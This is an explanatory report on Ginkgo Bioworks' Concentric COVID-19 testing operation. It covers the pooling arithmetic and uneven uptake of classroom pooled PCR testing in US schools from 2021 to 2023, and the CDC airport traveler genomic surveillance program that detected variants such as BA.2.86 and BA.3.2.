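# Concentric by Ginkgo: COVID-19 testing in schools, virus surveillance at airports, and the biosecurity business that followed

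## How a cell-engineering company came to sell COVID-19 tests

Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston biotechnology company, began selling COVID-19 tests under the name Concentric by Ginkgo in June 2020. Its first customers were businesses, schools and colleges that wanted to reopen. Ginkgo later tested schoolchildren a classroom at a time. It also worked with the airport testing company XpresCheck and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) to look for new variants of the virus among arriving air travelers. Ginkgo later renamed the operation Ginkgo Biosecurity and sold it in April 2026. The business is now a private company called Perimeter Systems.

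Five scientists from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) founded Ginkgo in 2008 to engineer microbes for other firms. A customer might want a microbe that makes a fragrance ingredient, or one that supplies nitrogen to corn. Ginkgo's staff designed the DNA, and an automated laboratory built and tested many versions of it. Customers paid for the laboratory work and usually gave Ginkgo a share of whatever the product later earned.

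Around 2017, Ginkgo also won contracts worth up to $64 million for biosecurity products, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Synthetic Biology Behemoth Aims to Police Its Own Industry*. Companies that make DNA to order check each request against the sequences of known dangerous organisms, but a virus missing from the list can slip through. Researchers at the University of Alberta had shown this by building horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA. Ginkgo set out to write software that would flag worrying orders before they shipped, with backing from the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a research agency of the US intelligence services. A related project aimed to tell whether a stretch of DNA had evolved naturally or been engineered. The Defense Department separately paid for work on enzymes to sense and destroy chemical or biological threats.

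Ginkgo's cell-engineering work did not involve testing people. In *Sequencing Sets an Unprecedented Pace for Developing Diagnostics During the Pandemic* (2020), a profile from the laboratory-automation society SLAS, Ginkgo scientist Keith Robison recalled that the company had no plan to enter diagnostics before the virus arrived. It did have a large building full of robots and DNA sequencing machines.

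### PCR, sequencing and variants

The standard laboratory test for COVID-19 detects the genetic material of the virus, SARS-CoV-2, on a swab. The virus carries its genes as RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, so the laboratory first converts any RNA in the sample into DNA. It then uses the polymerase chain reaction, or PCR, to copy any DNA that came from the virus. A machine heats the DNA until its two strands separate, then cools it so that an enzyme can build a new partner for each strand. Short pieces of DNA called primers, which match the virus, determine which stretch the enzyme copies. Each round roughly doubles the amount, so thirty rounds turn one copy into about a billion, enough for the machine to detect the glow of a dye. If no glow appears after about forty rounds, the result is negative.

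A PCR test shows whether a sample contains the virus. Genomic sequencing reads the virus's genetic code, about 30,000 letters long, to identify the variant. Variants are versions of the virus with distinct sets of mutations, which come from copying errors as the virus spreads. A variant may behave differently from others, for instance by spreading faster.

A sequencing machine can also do PCR's simpler job of detecting the virus, and Ginkgo's first plan depended on this. The laboratory attaches a short DNA tag, different for each person, to any viral material in a sample. It then mixes thousands of samples and reads only a short stretch of the virus from all of them in one run. A computer sorts the results by tag to identify who is infected.

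### The plan for a giant sequencing laboratory

Ginkgo first responded to the pandemic in March 2020 by setting aside $25 million of free laboratory work for groups developing tests, vaccines or treatments. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a national security research center, was the first recipient, according to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *MIT Lincoln Labs is first recipient of Ginkgo Bioworks COVID-19 support* (2020).

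By late May, Ginkgo Bioworks had announced $70 million from Illumina, General Atlantic and Viking Global Investors to build a testing facility in its Boston laboratories. General Atlantic and Viking already owned part of Ginkgo. Illumina makes the sequencing machines that the facility would use, so it stood to gain a large customer if the facility succeeded.

Ginkgo planned to use sequencers for testing because one might handle hundreds of thousands of samples a day, while a PCR machine handled a few thousand at most, according to Bloomberg's *Synthetic Bio Pioneer Ginkgo Raises $70 Million to Tackle Covid-19 Testing*. Jason Kelly, Ginkgo's chief executive, thought a facility the size of Ginkgo's could run half a million tests a day, when the entire United States was running between 300,000 and 450,000. Bloomberg also noted that swabs would still have to be collected and taken to the laboratory,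 a limit that sequencing did not remove.

Ginkgo launched the Concentric brand on June 18. In the launch announcement, Ginkgo Bioworks (2020) repeated its goal of running half a million tests a day in its own laboratory by the end of the year. The name, according to Ginkgo Bioworks' *Concentric by Ginkgo*, stood for the overlapping communities people live in and the layers of contact around each person. The sequencing test still needed an emergency use authorization, the Food and Drug Administration's permission to use a test during a crisis before full approval. Until the test was authorized, Concentric would send customers' samples to other certified laboratories that ran PCR.

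In July, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) awarded Ginkgo a contract to expand its sequencing capacity, worth up to about $40 million according to Ginkgo Bioworks (2020). The agency committed $6.57 million, about a sixth of that maximum, according to the federal procurement data in ProPublica's *Rapid Acceleration of Diagnostics (RADx) Advanced Technology Platforms (ATP)*. NIH (2020) expected 50,000 tests a day in September and 100,000 by the end of the year, a fifth of what Ginkgo had promised six weeks earlier.

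According to SLAS, in November the authorization request was with the regulator and a laboratory for 250,000 pooled samples a day was nearly complete. Later that month, Goldberg (2020) reported in *How A Biotech Startup Became A Mass COVID-19 Testing Lab* that Ginkgo expected to reach tens of thousands of tests a day by early December. All of these figures are for planned or expected capacity, not tests that Ginkgo had run.

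Meanwhile, Ginkgo was trying other routes into testing. It secured at least 10 million rapid antigen tests, which detect the virus's proteins without a laboratory, and invested in the New Jersey factory that made them (Ginkgo Bioworks, 2020). Five days later, Ginkgo announced that a federal lender, the US International Development Finance Corporation, had approved a loan of up to $1.1 billion for testing and vaccine manufacturing (Ginkgo Bioworks, 2020). On December 10, it announced a second sequencing laboratory, in the San Francisco Bay Area, with the drug-discovery company Octant (Ginkgo Bioworks, 2020). The laboratory would start at up to 10,000 tests a day and serve as a template for more sites around the country.

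### Why Ginkgo turned to other people's laboratories

By March 2021, Concentric's main business had shifted to selling pooled tests to schools. The samples went to PCR laboratories owned by others. Matt McKnight, the executive in charge, explained the change in a webinar, transcribed in the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Transcript from COVID-19 Testing Toolkit Webinar Series* (2021).

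McKnight started by distinguishing diagnostic testing, screening and surveillance. A diagnostic test guides the care of one person, usually someone who has symptoms or a known exposure. Screening means testing people who feel well, to find those who are infected and keep them from spreading the virus. Surveillance tracks how much virus is circulating in a population, where it is, and which variants are present, without needing to identify who tested positive. McKnight expected the country to build enough diagnostic testing without Ginkgo. The gap was in regular testing of people without symptoms, and the largest group still without it was the 51 million pupils in American schools.

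McKnight called the school service surveillance because Ginkgo collected no names and reported results by classroom. But a school that retests a class or sends it home after a positive result is screening that class. The distinction affects what counts as success, because screening should prevent infections, while surveillance can succeed by providing accurate, timely information even if nobody in the class benefits.

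Testing every pupil individually once a week would have taken about 10 million tests each school day. McKnight put the country's PCR capacity at roughly 2.5 million tests a day, much of it needed for sick people. There were enough antigen tests, at least in theory, but schools would have needed staff and certificates to use them, and experts disagreed about their accuracy. Pooling 5 to 25 swabs in one tube offered a way around the shortage. A laboratory that processed 10,000 tubes a day, as many already could, would be able to cover up to 250,000 pupils.

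So McKnight decided against what the webinar transcript calls a "mega lab" near Boston's airport. Ginkgo's own laboratory sent prepared samples to laboratories around the country to check that they could handle pooled swabs, and more than 40 had passed by March 2021. Samples from Maryland stayed in Maryland and those from Massachusetts went to Northeastern University in Boston, which shortened each tube's journey. The laboratories ran the PCR tests, and Ginkgo supplied the kits, shipping, training materials, and software for returning results. The list price was $150 for a tube of 25 swabs, or $6 a pupil. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Lessons from Ginkgo Bioworks and Concentric by Ginkgo* (2021) adds that the design was meant to take responsibility off teachers and nurses.

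McKnight dated the rethinking to September and October 2020, but Ginkgo was still announcing sequencing laboratories in December. *The Tools to End Pandemics*, a Ginkgo Bioworks overview from the same year, described a plan to run pooled tests on the company's own sequencers. Ginkgo probably pursued both plans for several months before settling on the stopgap. The limit that Bloomberg had pointed out in May proved to be the important one. McKnight came to see the work with schools, from persuading them to join to getting swabs into tubes, as the hard part of the problem, and a faster machine in Boston did little to help with it.

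Sequencing kept a smaller role. Laboratories could send positive pools back to Ginkgo, which sequenced the virus in them to find variants. Renee Wegrzyn, another Ginkgo executive, told the webinar's audience that the results showed where a variant was appearing but, without names, could not show who carried it.

### The arithmetic of pooling

How much pooling saves depends on how common the infection is. Suppose that a share p of people is infected and that n swabs go into each tube. One person's swab is free of virus with probability 1 − p. If infections are independent of one another, all n swabs are free of it with probability (1 − p)^n. The tube is therefore positive with probability

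1 − (1 − p)^n

Every tube needs one test, which comes to 1/n of a test per person. When a tube is positive, each person in it takes a second test. The expected number of tests per person is therefore

1/n + 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a school pools samples from 1,000 pupils into 50 tubes of 20 and 0.5% of the pupils are infected, about 9.5% of the tubes will be positive. The school will use 50 tests on the tubes and about 95 to retest the pupils in the positive tubes individually. That is 0.15 tests per person, or 85% fewer than testing everyone individually. If 5% are infected, 64% of the tubes will be positive and the school will need 0.69 tests per person. Above an infection rate of about 14%, pooling in tubes of 20 takes more tests than testing everyone individually.

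| Share infected | Positive tubes (20 swabs) | Tests per person, 20 swabs | Tests per person, 5 swabs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 9.5% | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| 1% | 18% | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 2% | 33% | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| 5% | 64% | 0.69 | 0.43 |

The best number of samples to pool in each tube falls as the virus becomes more common. The second column shows that pool positivity, the share of tubes that test positive, is a poor estimate of the share of people infected. It is 19 times as high as the share infected in the first row and 13 times as high in the last.

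McKnight's claim about capacity also needs qualifying. Testing 51 million pupils weekly in pools of 25 would take about 400,000 tests a school day, well within what American laboratories could do. But by the same formula, at an infection rate of 0.5%, nearly 12% of the pools would be positive, and retesting everybody in them would take another 1.2 million tests a day. If those were also PCR tests, the retesting would need three times as much laboratory capacity as the pooled tests. Massachusetts schools used rapid antigen tests for this step, so it did not add to the laboratories' work.

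Both formulas assume a perfect test and independent infections, but infections in a classroom are not independent. Children infect the classmates they sit with, and Ginkgo pooled samples by classroom, so infected pupils tended to share a tube. Pooling therefore requires fewer tests than the formula predicts. Suppose the 50 infected pupils in the 5% example are spread across ten classes, five in each. Only 10 of the 50 tubes are then positive, and the school needs 0.25 tests per person instead of 0.69. Clustering also makes the formula underestimate infections when it is used to work backward from tubes to people. With 20% of tubes positive, it gives an infection rate of 1.1%, when the true rate in this example is 5%.

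Pooling dilutes the virus, which undermines the assumption of a perfect test. When a laboratory mixes equal drops from 20 separate samples, virus from a single infected person is diluted 20-fold, and PCR needs about 4.3 extra rounds of doubling to find it. A faint infection may then fall below the limit of detection. Ginkgo's method probably diluted the virus less, because each swab released its virus straight into the shared tube, and the dilution depended only on how much more liquid a large tube needed than a small one. Several infected children in one tube would also strengthen the signal. Still, a false negative clears a whole class, and it makes the program look cheaper because nobody in that class takes a second test. Weekly testing gives some protection, since an infection too recent to detect on Monday will usually be much stronger a few days later, but the child may already have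 passed it on by the next Monday.

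## Pooled testing in schools, 2021 to 2023

### One classroom's week

A school that joined Concentric's program had to collect parents' signatures before testing began. Parents who signed Ginkgo Bioworks' *COVID-19 Pooled Testing Consent*, a form from January 2021, agreed to a test of the group, not a medical diagnosis of their own child. They accepted that the school would see the results and that a pooled test might be more likely to miss an infection than an individual test. They also allowed Ginkgo to sequence any viruses and other microbes on the swabs.

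Maine described its weekly routine in October 2021 in an account published by the CDC (2021). Pupils from second grade up usually swabbed their own noses while a trained adult watched. They stood at least six feet apart because they had to lower their masks. A sixth-grader told Maine Public (2021) that swirling the short swab in each nostril was much better than an earlier test that had brought tears to his eyes. Each pupil then dropped the swab into the class's tube, which held at most 25 swabs. McKnight told the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security webinar that the tube could stand in a coffee mug at the front of the room and that a whole class took about eight minutes.

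Maine asked schools to pool samples from the same people each week, and to pool teachers' samples with those of their pupils. If teachers had been pooled together, a positive result would have left several classes without a teacher while they all took second tests. Anyone who had tested positive in the past 90 days did not take part, since PCR can pick up leftover viral material long after an infection has ended.

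A courier took the tubes to a laboratory the same day, and the results appeared in Ginkgo's software within 24 to 48 hours. If a tube was positive, everyone whose sample was in it took individual antigen or PCR tests until the school found the infected person, who went home to isolate. Unvaccinated pupils in the program could stay in class after close contact with a school case, while those outside it had to quarantine for 10 days, which gave families a strong reason to sign up.

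Concentric by Ginkgo told parents in an information sheet, *Hello and welcome to your pooled testing program!*, that its test agreed with an authorized PCR test on 96% of positives and all negatives, but it did not give the number of samples. Research on another company's program, which covered 93 schools and 18 universities, offers some support. *Implementation of a pooled surveillance testing program for asymptomatic SARS-CoV-2 infections* found that PCR detected the virus as well in pools of up to 24 saliva samples as in individual samples. The dilution caused by pooling was probably a smaller weakness than the week between tests.

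### Laboratories, states and federal money

Ginkgo ran the sign-up and logistics, and partner laboratories ran the PCR tests. Northeastern University's laboratory hoped to receive 5,000 to 8,000 samples a day (Northeastern University, 2021). In May 2021, Ginkgo added Quest Diagnostics, which could run 300,000 COVID-19 PCR tests a day, to a network of 61 laboratories. McKnight said this was enough to test all 60 million pupils, teachers and school staff every week (Proffitt, 2021).

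That would have taken 480,000 tubes each school day, with 25 swabs in every tube. By then Concentric had tested 371,936 swabs in 41,548 tubes, or about nine in each, partly because Massachusetts allowed no more than ten. At nine swabs a tube, the national plan would have needed 1.3 million tubes a day, and the price would have been about $17 a pupil instead of $6.

The program had begun with a free pilot, which Ginkgo Bioworks (2020) announced on December 23. For five weeks from January 4, Ginkgo would pay for the kits and laboratory work, and schools would handle the swabbing and talk to families. More than 100 schools were taking part when Massachusetts chose Ginkgo in February as a provider for its pooled testing program. Ginkgo Bioworks (2021) called the state's program the first state-sponsored one in the country. The other providers included CIC Health and Project Beacon, according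 to Government Technology. The state would pay until March 28, after which schools could use federal relief money.

Much more federal money followed in March 2021, when the Biden administration announced $10 billion for states and some cities to test people in schools, with or without symptoms, according to Chalkbeat's *$10 billion coming to states for COVID testing in schools*. Missouri's share was about $185 million, according to the Missouri Department of Health and Senior Services' *Missouri DHSS and DESE bring pooled COVID-19 testing to K-12 classrooms* (2021).

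McKnight had assumed that schools had little money for testing and designed the service to be cheap. With federal funds, states could buy labor as well as kits. In California's Sweetwater Union High School District, a Concentric team came to the schools each week, set up the equipment and supervised the swabbing, according to the district's *Sweetwater District Combats Spread of COVID-19 With Pooled Testing Program*. Pennsylvania awarded Ginkgo a contract worth up to $87 million for the 2021–22 school year, and Missouri started enrolling schools in August 2021.

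By March 2022, Concentric had tested more than 7.2 million samples and was serving over 280,000 people a week, according to Ginkgo Bioworks (2022). McKnight had aimed to test every American pupil every week. Even if all 280,000 people were pupils, they made up about half a percent of the pupils in the country.

### Why few schools joined

Most schools eligible for the free service did not use it. Missouri began enrollment on August 23, the day many pupils returned to class. About eight weeks into the school year, only five districts or independent schools had signed up with Ginkgo, and another 13 districts started the following week, according to KCUR's *Missouri's K-12 schools can access free COVID testing* (2021). When the contract ended in June 2022, 119 of the state's 2,000 or so schools had taken part. Ginkgo had tested 73,440 swabs, and Missouri had paid it $16.67 million, according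 to KSMU's *Missouri spent $16 million on a COVID testing program for schools* (2022).

That is about $227 a swab, far more than $6, though the contract also covered training, staffing and data processing. Officials had expected to spend much more, $77 million by the end of January. Some districts told reporters that they already had their own testing plans when the program appeared, and others did not want to give their staff more work. There was demand for testing outside Ginkgo's program, as 147 districts contracted directly with the state, in deals worth a little over $42 million.

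Pennsylvania had a similar start. Only 396 of its more than 5,000 schools had signed up by September 30, 2021 (Spotlight PA, 2021). By mid-February, 750 had signed up, but only about half of those were testing, according to Spotlight PA's *As virus surged, few Pa. schools signed up for free COVID-19 testing*. The superintendent in Charleroi, south of Pittsburgh, declined because the district's nurses were already tracing contacts, sometimes from cafeteria security footage, and he thought testing would increase their work tenfold.

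Ginkgo responded by sending its own teams. In Kansas City, the school nurse only had to provide a list of who had signed up, the district's director of nursing told KCUR. But in autumn 2021 Ginkgo and the schools were hiring in the same tight labor market. By late September more than 440 Maine schools had joined, but only a little more than a quarter had begun weekly testing. A few districts were still waiting for promised staff, according to Maine Public. One in Farmington had advertised for a testing coordinator and found nobody, so its curriculum coordinator expected to do the job herself.

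Take-up was also slow outside Ginkgo's program. Texas had used less than $4 million of its $800 million by December 2021, according to *Hundreds of millions of dollars are going unspent for COVID testing* (Dunbar, 2021), which cited a shortage of nurses, leftover tests and resistance from parents.

Many families did not join even when their school did, and a negative pooled result is weak reassurance about a class if half the students are not in the pool. Maine's participation peaked in December 2021 at 40% of the people in participating schools, according to the Maine Department of Education's *Mills Administration Announces Pooled Testing for COVID-19 in Maine Schools to Conclude* (2022). The State of Maine (2022) had given a figure of 60% in January, so the two announcements must have counted participation differently. Concentric told the state that Maine's rate was among the highest in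 the country.

The research firm Mathematica followed six places that tested pupils in 2020–21 and found that participation ranged from under 1% of a district's pupils to 68%. *Implementing Covid-19 Routine Testing in K–12 Schools* (Vohra, Rowan and colleagues, 2021) recommended electronic consent forms, classroom testing and, where the law allowed, testing pupils unless their parents objected.

### Finding cases and reducing spread

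There appears to be no controlled evaluation of Concentric's school program. The available evidence is mostly counts of tests, which can show that the program found infections but not how many it prevented. According to the Maine Department of Education, schools in the state sent in 128,990 tubes between May 2021 and April 1, 2022, and 11,679 (9.1%) were positive. Some of the infected people would have developed symptoms and taken a test anyway, so the program contributed less than the count suggests.

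Massachusetts found much less in early 2021. AP's *State finds low positivity rate in school pooled testing* reported that the state's program had tested nearly 159,000 people and that under 1% of tubes were positive. State officials took this as a sign that the virus was hardly spreading in schools.

*Pooled RT-qPCR testing for SARS-CoV-2 surveillance in schools* describes a German study of 14 schools and other educational facilities in late 2020. Of 2,218 pupil pools, 41 were positive, and retesting individual pupils on the same or the following day identified 36 cases. The trial randomized participants to different ways of taking the sample and had no untested control group, so it could not measure the effect of testing on spread.

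The argument that testing greatly reduces spread rests on models. *Passing the Test* simulated the 30 days after one infected person enters a school. In high schools that took few other precautions, one case led to an average of 80 more, and weekly screening cut that to 4.5. In similar elementary schools, weekly screening cut the average from 2.0 to 0.8. *The impact of school-based mitigation measures on the transmission of respiratory pathogens*, which fitted a model to contact-tracing data from Reggio Emilia in Italy, also supported adding weekly screening to contact tracing and class quarantines. But the model assumed that everyone took part, and no American state came close to full participation.

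The best evidence from real schools is much less dramatic. *Impacts of testing and immunity acquired through vaccination and infection* (Branch-Elliman, Ertem and colleagues, 2024) studied Massachusetts schools in 2021–22, when CIC Health was the state's testing partner. It matched 451 schools that began pooled testing on September 19, 2021 with 451 similar schools that had not, and followed both groups for 12 weeks.

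Their main measure came from a separate program called test-to-stay, in which pupils exposed to a case at school took a daily antigen test instead of quarantining at home. If pooled testing removed infected pupils early, fewer of their exposed classmates should have tested positive, and the researchers found this in elementary, middle and mixed-grade schools. The high-school estimate was in the same direction but too imprecise to distinguish from no effect. When they counted positive results from every kind of test, only the mixed-grade schools showed a clear difference.

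The differences were small. The largest was reported as a 3% reduction, which almost certainly does not mean three percentage points, since positivity in test-to-stay was as low as 0.61% that autumn. Schools also chose whether to test, so the two groups may have differed in ways that matching missed, and at least one author worked for CIC Health. Still, a small effect is plausible, because only about 59% of pupils in the testing schools had consented and Massachusetts required masks, whereas in the models testing helped most in schools with few precautions. *A modeling study on SARS-CoV-2 transmissions in primary and middle schools* used weekly test results from Illinois and found more transmission in the community than within schools, which school screening can reduce only to a limited extent.

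Screening that reduces spread can also keep children out of class. In Mathematica's simulations, pooled PCR was generally the best way to reduce spread in higher-risk schools, but the strategies that reduced it most also led to the most lost days of in-person teaching. Vohra and colleagues weighed those lost days against a lower risk of an outbreak big enough to close the school. The largest reported saving in Massachusetts, which Branch-Elliman and colleagues estimated at more than 750,000 school days, came from test-to-stay rather than pooled testing. Those days counted as saved because pupils would otherwise have had to quarantine for 10 days. Maine's quarantine exemption for pupils in pooled testing probably saved days for the same reason. Portland's schools reported far fewer quarantines at one elementary school, according to the State of Maine (2021), but that is a single example.

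### Omicron and the move to home tests

In January 2022, with the Omicron variant spreading, the share of positive tubes in Maine reached 28%. Pooling still saved laboratory work at that level, since testing ten swabs per tube would have required 0.38 tests per person, including retests. But the retests happened in schools. Maine had 61,923 participants early that month, and if 28% of them were in positive tubes, schools faced about 17,000 individual tests in a week, compared with about 600 if the share had been 1%.

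The state had already advised schools to use smaller pools when many tested positive. If infections were independent, halving the pool size to five swabs would have cut the retests to a little over 9,000, still far more than an overstretched nurse's office could handle.

Pooled testing was also slow. In Pennsylvania, results took an average of about 30 hours from test registration (Shah 2024, *COVID-19 testing at K-12 schools across Pennsylvania*), and the follow-up came after that. When Maine announced in April 2022 that it would stop pooled testing, officials said the BA.2 form of Omicron spread so fast that an infected person would probably pass it on before the program found them. A home antigen test is less sensitive than PCR, but it gives a result in minutes, and a family can repeat it two days later. In a cost-effectiveness model, *COVID-19 Testing Strategies for K-12 Schools in California*,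 weekly antigen testing was the best choice at moderate levels of infection, and testing twice a week was worth its cost when the virus was widespread.

Home tests also moved the work of testing out of schools. Vermont had begun considering them in early December because of the load on nurses, before Omicron forced a hurried change, according to *School COVID-19 Testing Legislative Summary* (French, 2022). Massachusetts replaced test-to-stay with weekly home tests at the end of January but kept pooled testing through the school year. With home tests, schools could no longer tell how many children had taken a test, and laboratories received no samples to sequence.

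Maine offered its schools 1.1 million home tests, enough for five or six per person, and ended pooled testing on May 13, 2022. Missouri let its contract with Ginkgo expire on June 30 and encouraged schools to hand out home tests the following year. Pennsylvania kept Ginkgo for 2022–23, when 638 schools enrolled. By then the Pennsylvania Department of Health recommended pooled testing mainly when COVID-19 community levels were high, for high-risk activities, or around holidays and the start of the school year (*Public Health Guidance for School Testing*, 2022). Shah reported that the Pennsylvania program screened close to 250,000 pupils and staff and handed out more than a million home tests over the two years.

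## Looking for new variants at US airports with the CDC and XpresCheck

### Why the CDC turned to an airport spa company

Home tests suited schools that only wanted to know who was infected, but they gave laboratories no samples to sequence. The CDC needed sequencing to learn which variants were entering the country. Before the pandemic, surveillance of travelers relied largely on clinics. A traveler had to feel ill and see a doctor, the doctor had to order the right test, and a laboratory might then sequence a positive sample. *Leveraging a Strategic Public–Private Partnership to Launch an Airport-Based Pathogen Monitoring Program* (Friedman, Morfino and Ernst, 2025) reports that this process was slow and that nearly half of people infected with SARS-CoV-2 had no symptoms.

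In early 2021, US health officials wanted to collect virus samples from people getting off international flights. Genetic sequences from the samples would show which variants were arriving and from where. Because the goal was not to diagnose passengers or trace their contacts, a program would not need their names and could test them in groups.

Working in airports was a large part of the difficulty, because someone had to recruit passengers in restricted areas, using staff with security clearance, without slowing anyone down. XpresSpa Group, now called XWELL, sold manicures and massages in airports and had already begun testing departing travelers for COVID-19 under the name XpresCheck. The CDC heard about the company and brought it in. XpresCheck's staff recruit travelers and collect samples, and Ginkgo organizes the laboratory testing and sequencing. The CDC leads the program, called Traveler-based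 Genomic Surveillance (TGS), and its own laboratories try to grow selected viruses for further study.

The partners began a pilot in September 2021. When scientists identified the Omicron variant that November, they expanded it to several airports within days.

### From the arrivals area to a public database

XpresCheck's staff approach travelers from a booth in the airport. According to the CDC's *Traveler Recruitment Script and FAQs*, adults who agree to take part scan a code to register and give consent. They answer questions about where they have been and when they last had COVID-19 or a vaccine, then swab their own noses. Staff do not collect names, and volunteers do not receive their results. They can take home a free antigen test, the only way the program helps them find out whether they are infected. In McKnight's terms, this is surveillance without the element of screening that the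 school program had.

In the program's first winter, staff put 5 to 25 swabs in each pool and grouped them by the country the flight came from. A positive pool could therefore be traced to a country but not to a passenger. The CDC's *Traveler-based SARS-CoV-2 Genomic Surveillance Overview* gives an early timeline in which the laboratory ran PCR on day 2, sequenced the virus in positive pools, and uploaded the results on day 8 to GISAID, a database where laboratories worldwide share virus genomes. Friedman and colleagues give slightly longer times, 24 to 48 hours for PCR and up to 10 days for a sequence.

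By 2023, the program was collecting two swabs from each traveler. One goes into a pool of no more than ten swabs for testing, and the laboratory keeps the other in reserve. If the pool is positive, the laboratory sequences the mixture, then tests the reserve swabs one by one and sequences those that are positive. This links a genome to one traveler's itinerary without using the traveler's name.

### Results from the first winter

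*The Impact of Traveler-Based Genomic Surveillance on SARS-CoV-2 Variant Detection* (Appiah, Smith and colleagues, 2022) covers 28,656 travelers who took part at four airports between November 29, 2021 and April 24, 2022. Their flights came from 16 countries. Of 2,666 pools, 504 (19%) were positive, and the share reached 46% in the first full week of January.

Running the pooling formula backward gives a rough idea of how many travelers were infected. The average pool held about 10.7 swabs, so the infected share p is

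p = 1 − (1 − 0.189)^(1/10.7) ≈ 0.019

That is about 2% over the whole period, and about 5.6% in the worst week if the pools were the same size then. The calculation assumes equal pool sizes, a steady infection rate, independent infections and a test that misses nobody. None of these assumptions is quite true. The infection rate rose and fell with the Omicron wave, and clustering and dilution affect travelers' pools as they do classroom pools. These departures all tend to make the estimate too low.

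Travelers also received a saliva kit to use three to five days after arrival and mail to the laboratory. Of 3,804 samples, 285 (7.5%) were positive, almost four times the estimate from the pools. Some people had probably caught the virus too recently for an airport swab to detect it. Travelers had also needed a negative test before flying, which would have kept many people with easily detected infections off the plane. Those who felt ill may also have been more likely to mail a sample.

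The program reported the Omicron sublineage BA.2 seven days before anyone else in the United States, and BA.3 forty-three days before anyone else in North America. In April, positivity rose among travelers on flights from South Africa, matching the rise in cases there.

The more viruses the program sequences, the rarer the variants it can find. If a variant makes up a share f of infections, the chance that it appears at least once among N sequences is 1 − (1 − f)^N. Foote, Bouchard and colleagues (2026) used this kind of reasoning in *A Pilot Surveillance Program to Identify Emerging SARS-CoV-2 Variants in International Travelers* to evaluate a pilot that California's health department ran on its own at San Francisco International Airport from June to November 2021. The pilot enrolled 19,008 people, 2.1% of arriving international travelers, but they had to test themselves at home, and only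 about a quarter returned a result. The state obtained ten sequences, all of the already dominant Delta variant. With full participation it might have obtained 30 a month, enough to be 95% sure of catching a variant that caused 10% of infections.

The CDC program collected its swabs at the airport and averaged about 100 positive pools a month that winter. If each pool had yielded one good sequence, the program would have had a 95% chance in a given month of detecting a variant that made up about 3% of infections. For a variant at 0.5%, the chance would have been about 40%.

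### Aircraft waste and terminal air

Swabs depend on volunteers, but infected people also shed the virus in feces and urine. In August and September 2022, Ginkgo and the CDC tried testing toilet waste from planes arriving at New York's John F. Kennedy airport (JFK) from Britain, France and the Netherlands. *Aircraft Wastewater Surveillance for Early Detection of SARS-CoV-2 Variants* (Morfino, Bart and colleagues, 2023) describes a device that fits between the aircraft's waste outlet and the service truck's hose. It collected about a liter from each of 88 flights and added about three minutes to each plane's servicing.

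The laboratory tested 80 of the samples and found the virus in 65 (81%). Only 25 yielded a genome good enough to identify the variant. Those 25 samples contained 27 genomes, nearly all BA.5, which matched what was circulating in Western Europe. One sample can cover everyone who used the toilet on a flight, but it cannot distinguish passengers who started their journey in Amsterdam from those who connected there. Genetic material may also remain in the tank from an earlier flight. On short flights, many passengers never use the toilet.

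An automated sampler at an airport's triturator, the facility where service trucks empty their tanks, collects mixed waste from many aircraft before it joins the terminal's sewage. One sample can cover 24 hours of arrivals, but it doesn't show which flight the virus came from.

The partners have also sampled air. In *Multimodal genomic surveillance for respiratory pathogens at four U.S. international airports*, Gratalo, Friedman and colleagues (2026) describe placing machines near customs and immigration areas at San Francisco, Newark, Washington Dulles and Dallas/Fort Worth between October 2023 and August 2024. Each machine drew 200 liters of air a minute through a foam filter for ten hours a day. The researchers compared the air results from San Francisco and Dulles with results from wastewater and traveler swabs at the same two airports, and with clinical tests from across the country.

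For influenza A, the share of positive air samples closely followed the national share of positive tests, with a correlation of 0.86 (1 is a perfect match). The correlation was 0.73 with travelers' swabs and 0.48 with aircraft wastewater. But the study covered only one flu season, and any two measures that rise in winter and fall in spring will correlate well.

SARS-CoV-2, by contrast, was in 98% of the air samples, so the researchers compared the amount of virus instead and found no significant correlation with any of the other measures. Detecting a virus that is almost always present provides little information, though sequencing it can still show which variants are there. But two new variants, KP.2 and KP.3, appeared in wastewater about six weeks before they appeared in air. The wastewater came from individual aircraft at Dulles and from a triturator at San Francisco, so it is hard to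 separate the effect of the method from that of the airport. Virus in terminal air can also come from airport workers and domestic passengers, so a variant found there may not have arrived from abroad.

### BA.2.86 and BA.3.2

In mid-August 2023, laboratories in Denmark and Israel identified BA.2.86, a variant with more than 30 changes in the spike protein, the part of the virus that attaches to human cells and that most protective antibodies target. The TGS program already had a sample in a pool of ten swabs collected at Dulles on August 10, according to *Early Identification of the SARS-CoV-2 Omicron BA.2.86 Variant* (Bart, Rothstein and colleagues, 2023). Sequencing identified the variant in the pool on August 17, and by August 20 the laboratory had traced it to a swab from a US resident returning from Japan.

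Before this sequence, laboratories had made public only one BA.2.86 sequence from the United States and six worldwide. The CDC alerted the Japanese authorities, and Japan reported its own first sequence 17 days after this one. The CDC's laboratory could not grow the virus from the swab, so researchers could not use this sample to test antibodies or drugs against it. JN.1, a descendant of BA.2.86, later replaced the viruses that had been dominant in the United States.

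The program had a much longer lead within the United States with BA.3.2, which has 70 to 75 changes in its spike protein relative to JN.1 and the strain used in the 2025–26 vaccines. The dates below come from *Early Detection and Surveillance of the SARS-CoV-2 Variant BA.3.2* (Shakya, Ma and colleagues, 2026).

| Date | Place | Source of the sample | Days since first sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 22, 2024 | South Africa | Five-year-old boy | 0 |
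| March 17, 2025 | Mozambique | Patient surveillance | 115 |
| April 12, 2025 | Netherlands | Patient surveillance | 141 |
| April 29, 2025 | Germany | Patient surveillance | 158 |
| June 27, 2025 | San Francisco airport | Traveler from the Netherlands | 217 |
| November 11, 2025 | Rhode Island | Community wastewater | 354 |
| December 4, 2025 | United States | First of three early patient samples | 377 |

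The airport swab gave early notice that BA.3.2 had reached the United States, four and a half months before it was detected in community wastewater and more than five months before the first known US patient. But the variant had long been spreading elsewhere. South Africa had found it seven months before San Francisco did, and Gavi, the vaccine alliance, cites genetic evidence that it probably emerged between December 2023 and July 2024.

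A single infected traveler also does not show that a variant is spreading. Evidence of spread came mainly from community wastewater, where laboratories had found BA.3.2 in 260 samples from 29 states and Puerto Rico by March 12, 2026. By then the airport program had found it in six travelers and three aircraft wastewater samples. Two of the first four travelers had come from Japan and Kenya, which had not reported the variant as of February, so the program was also supplementing other countries' surveillance.

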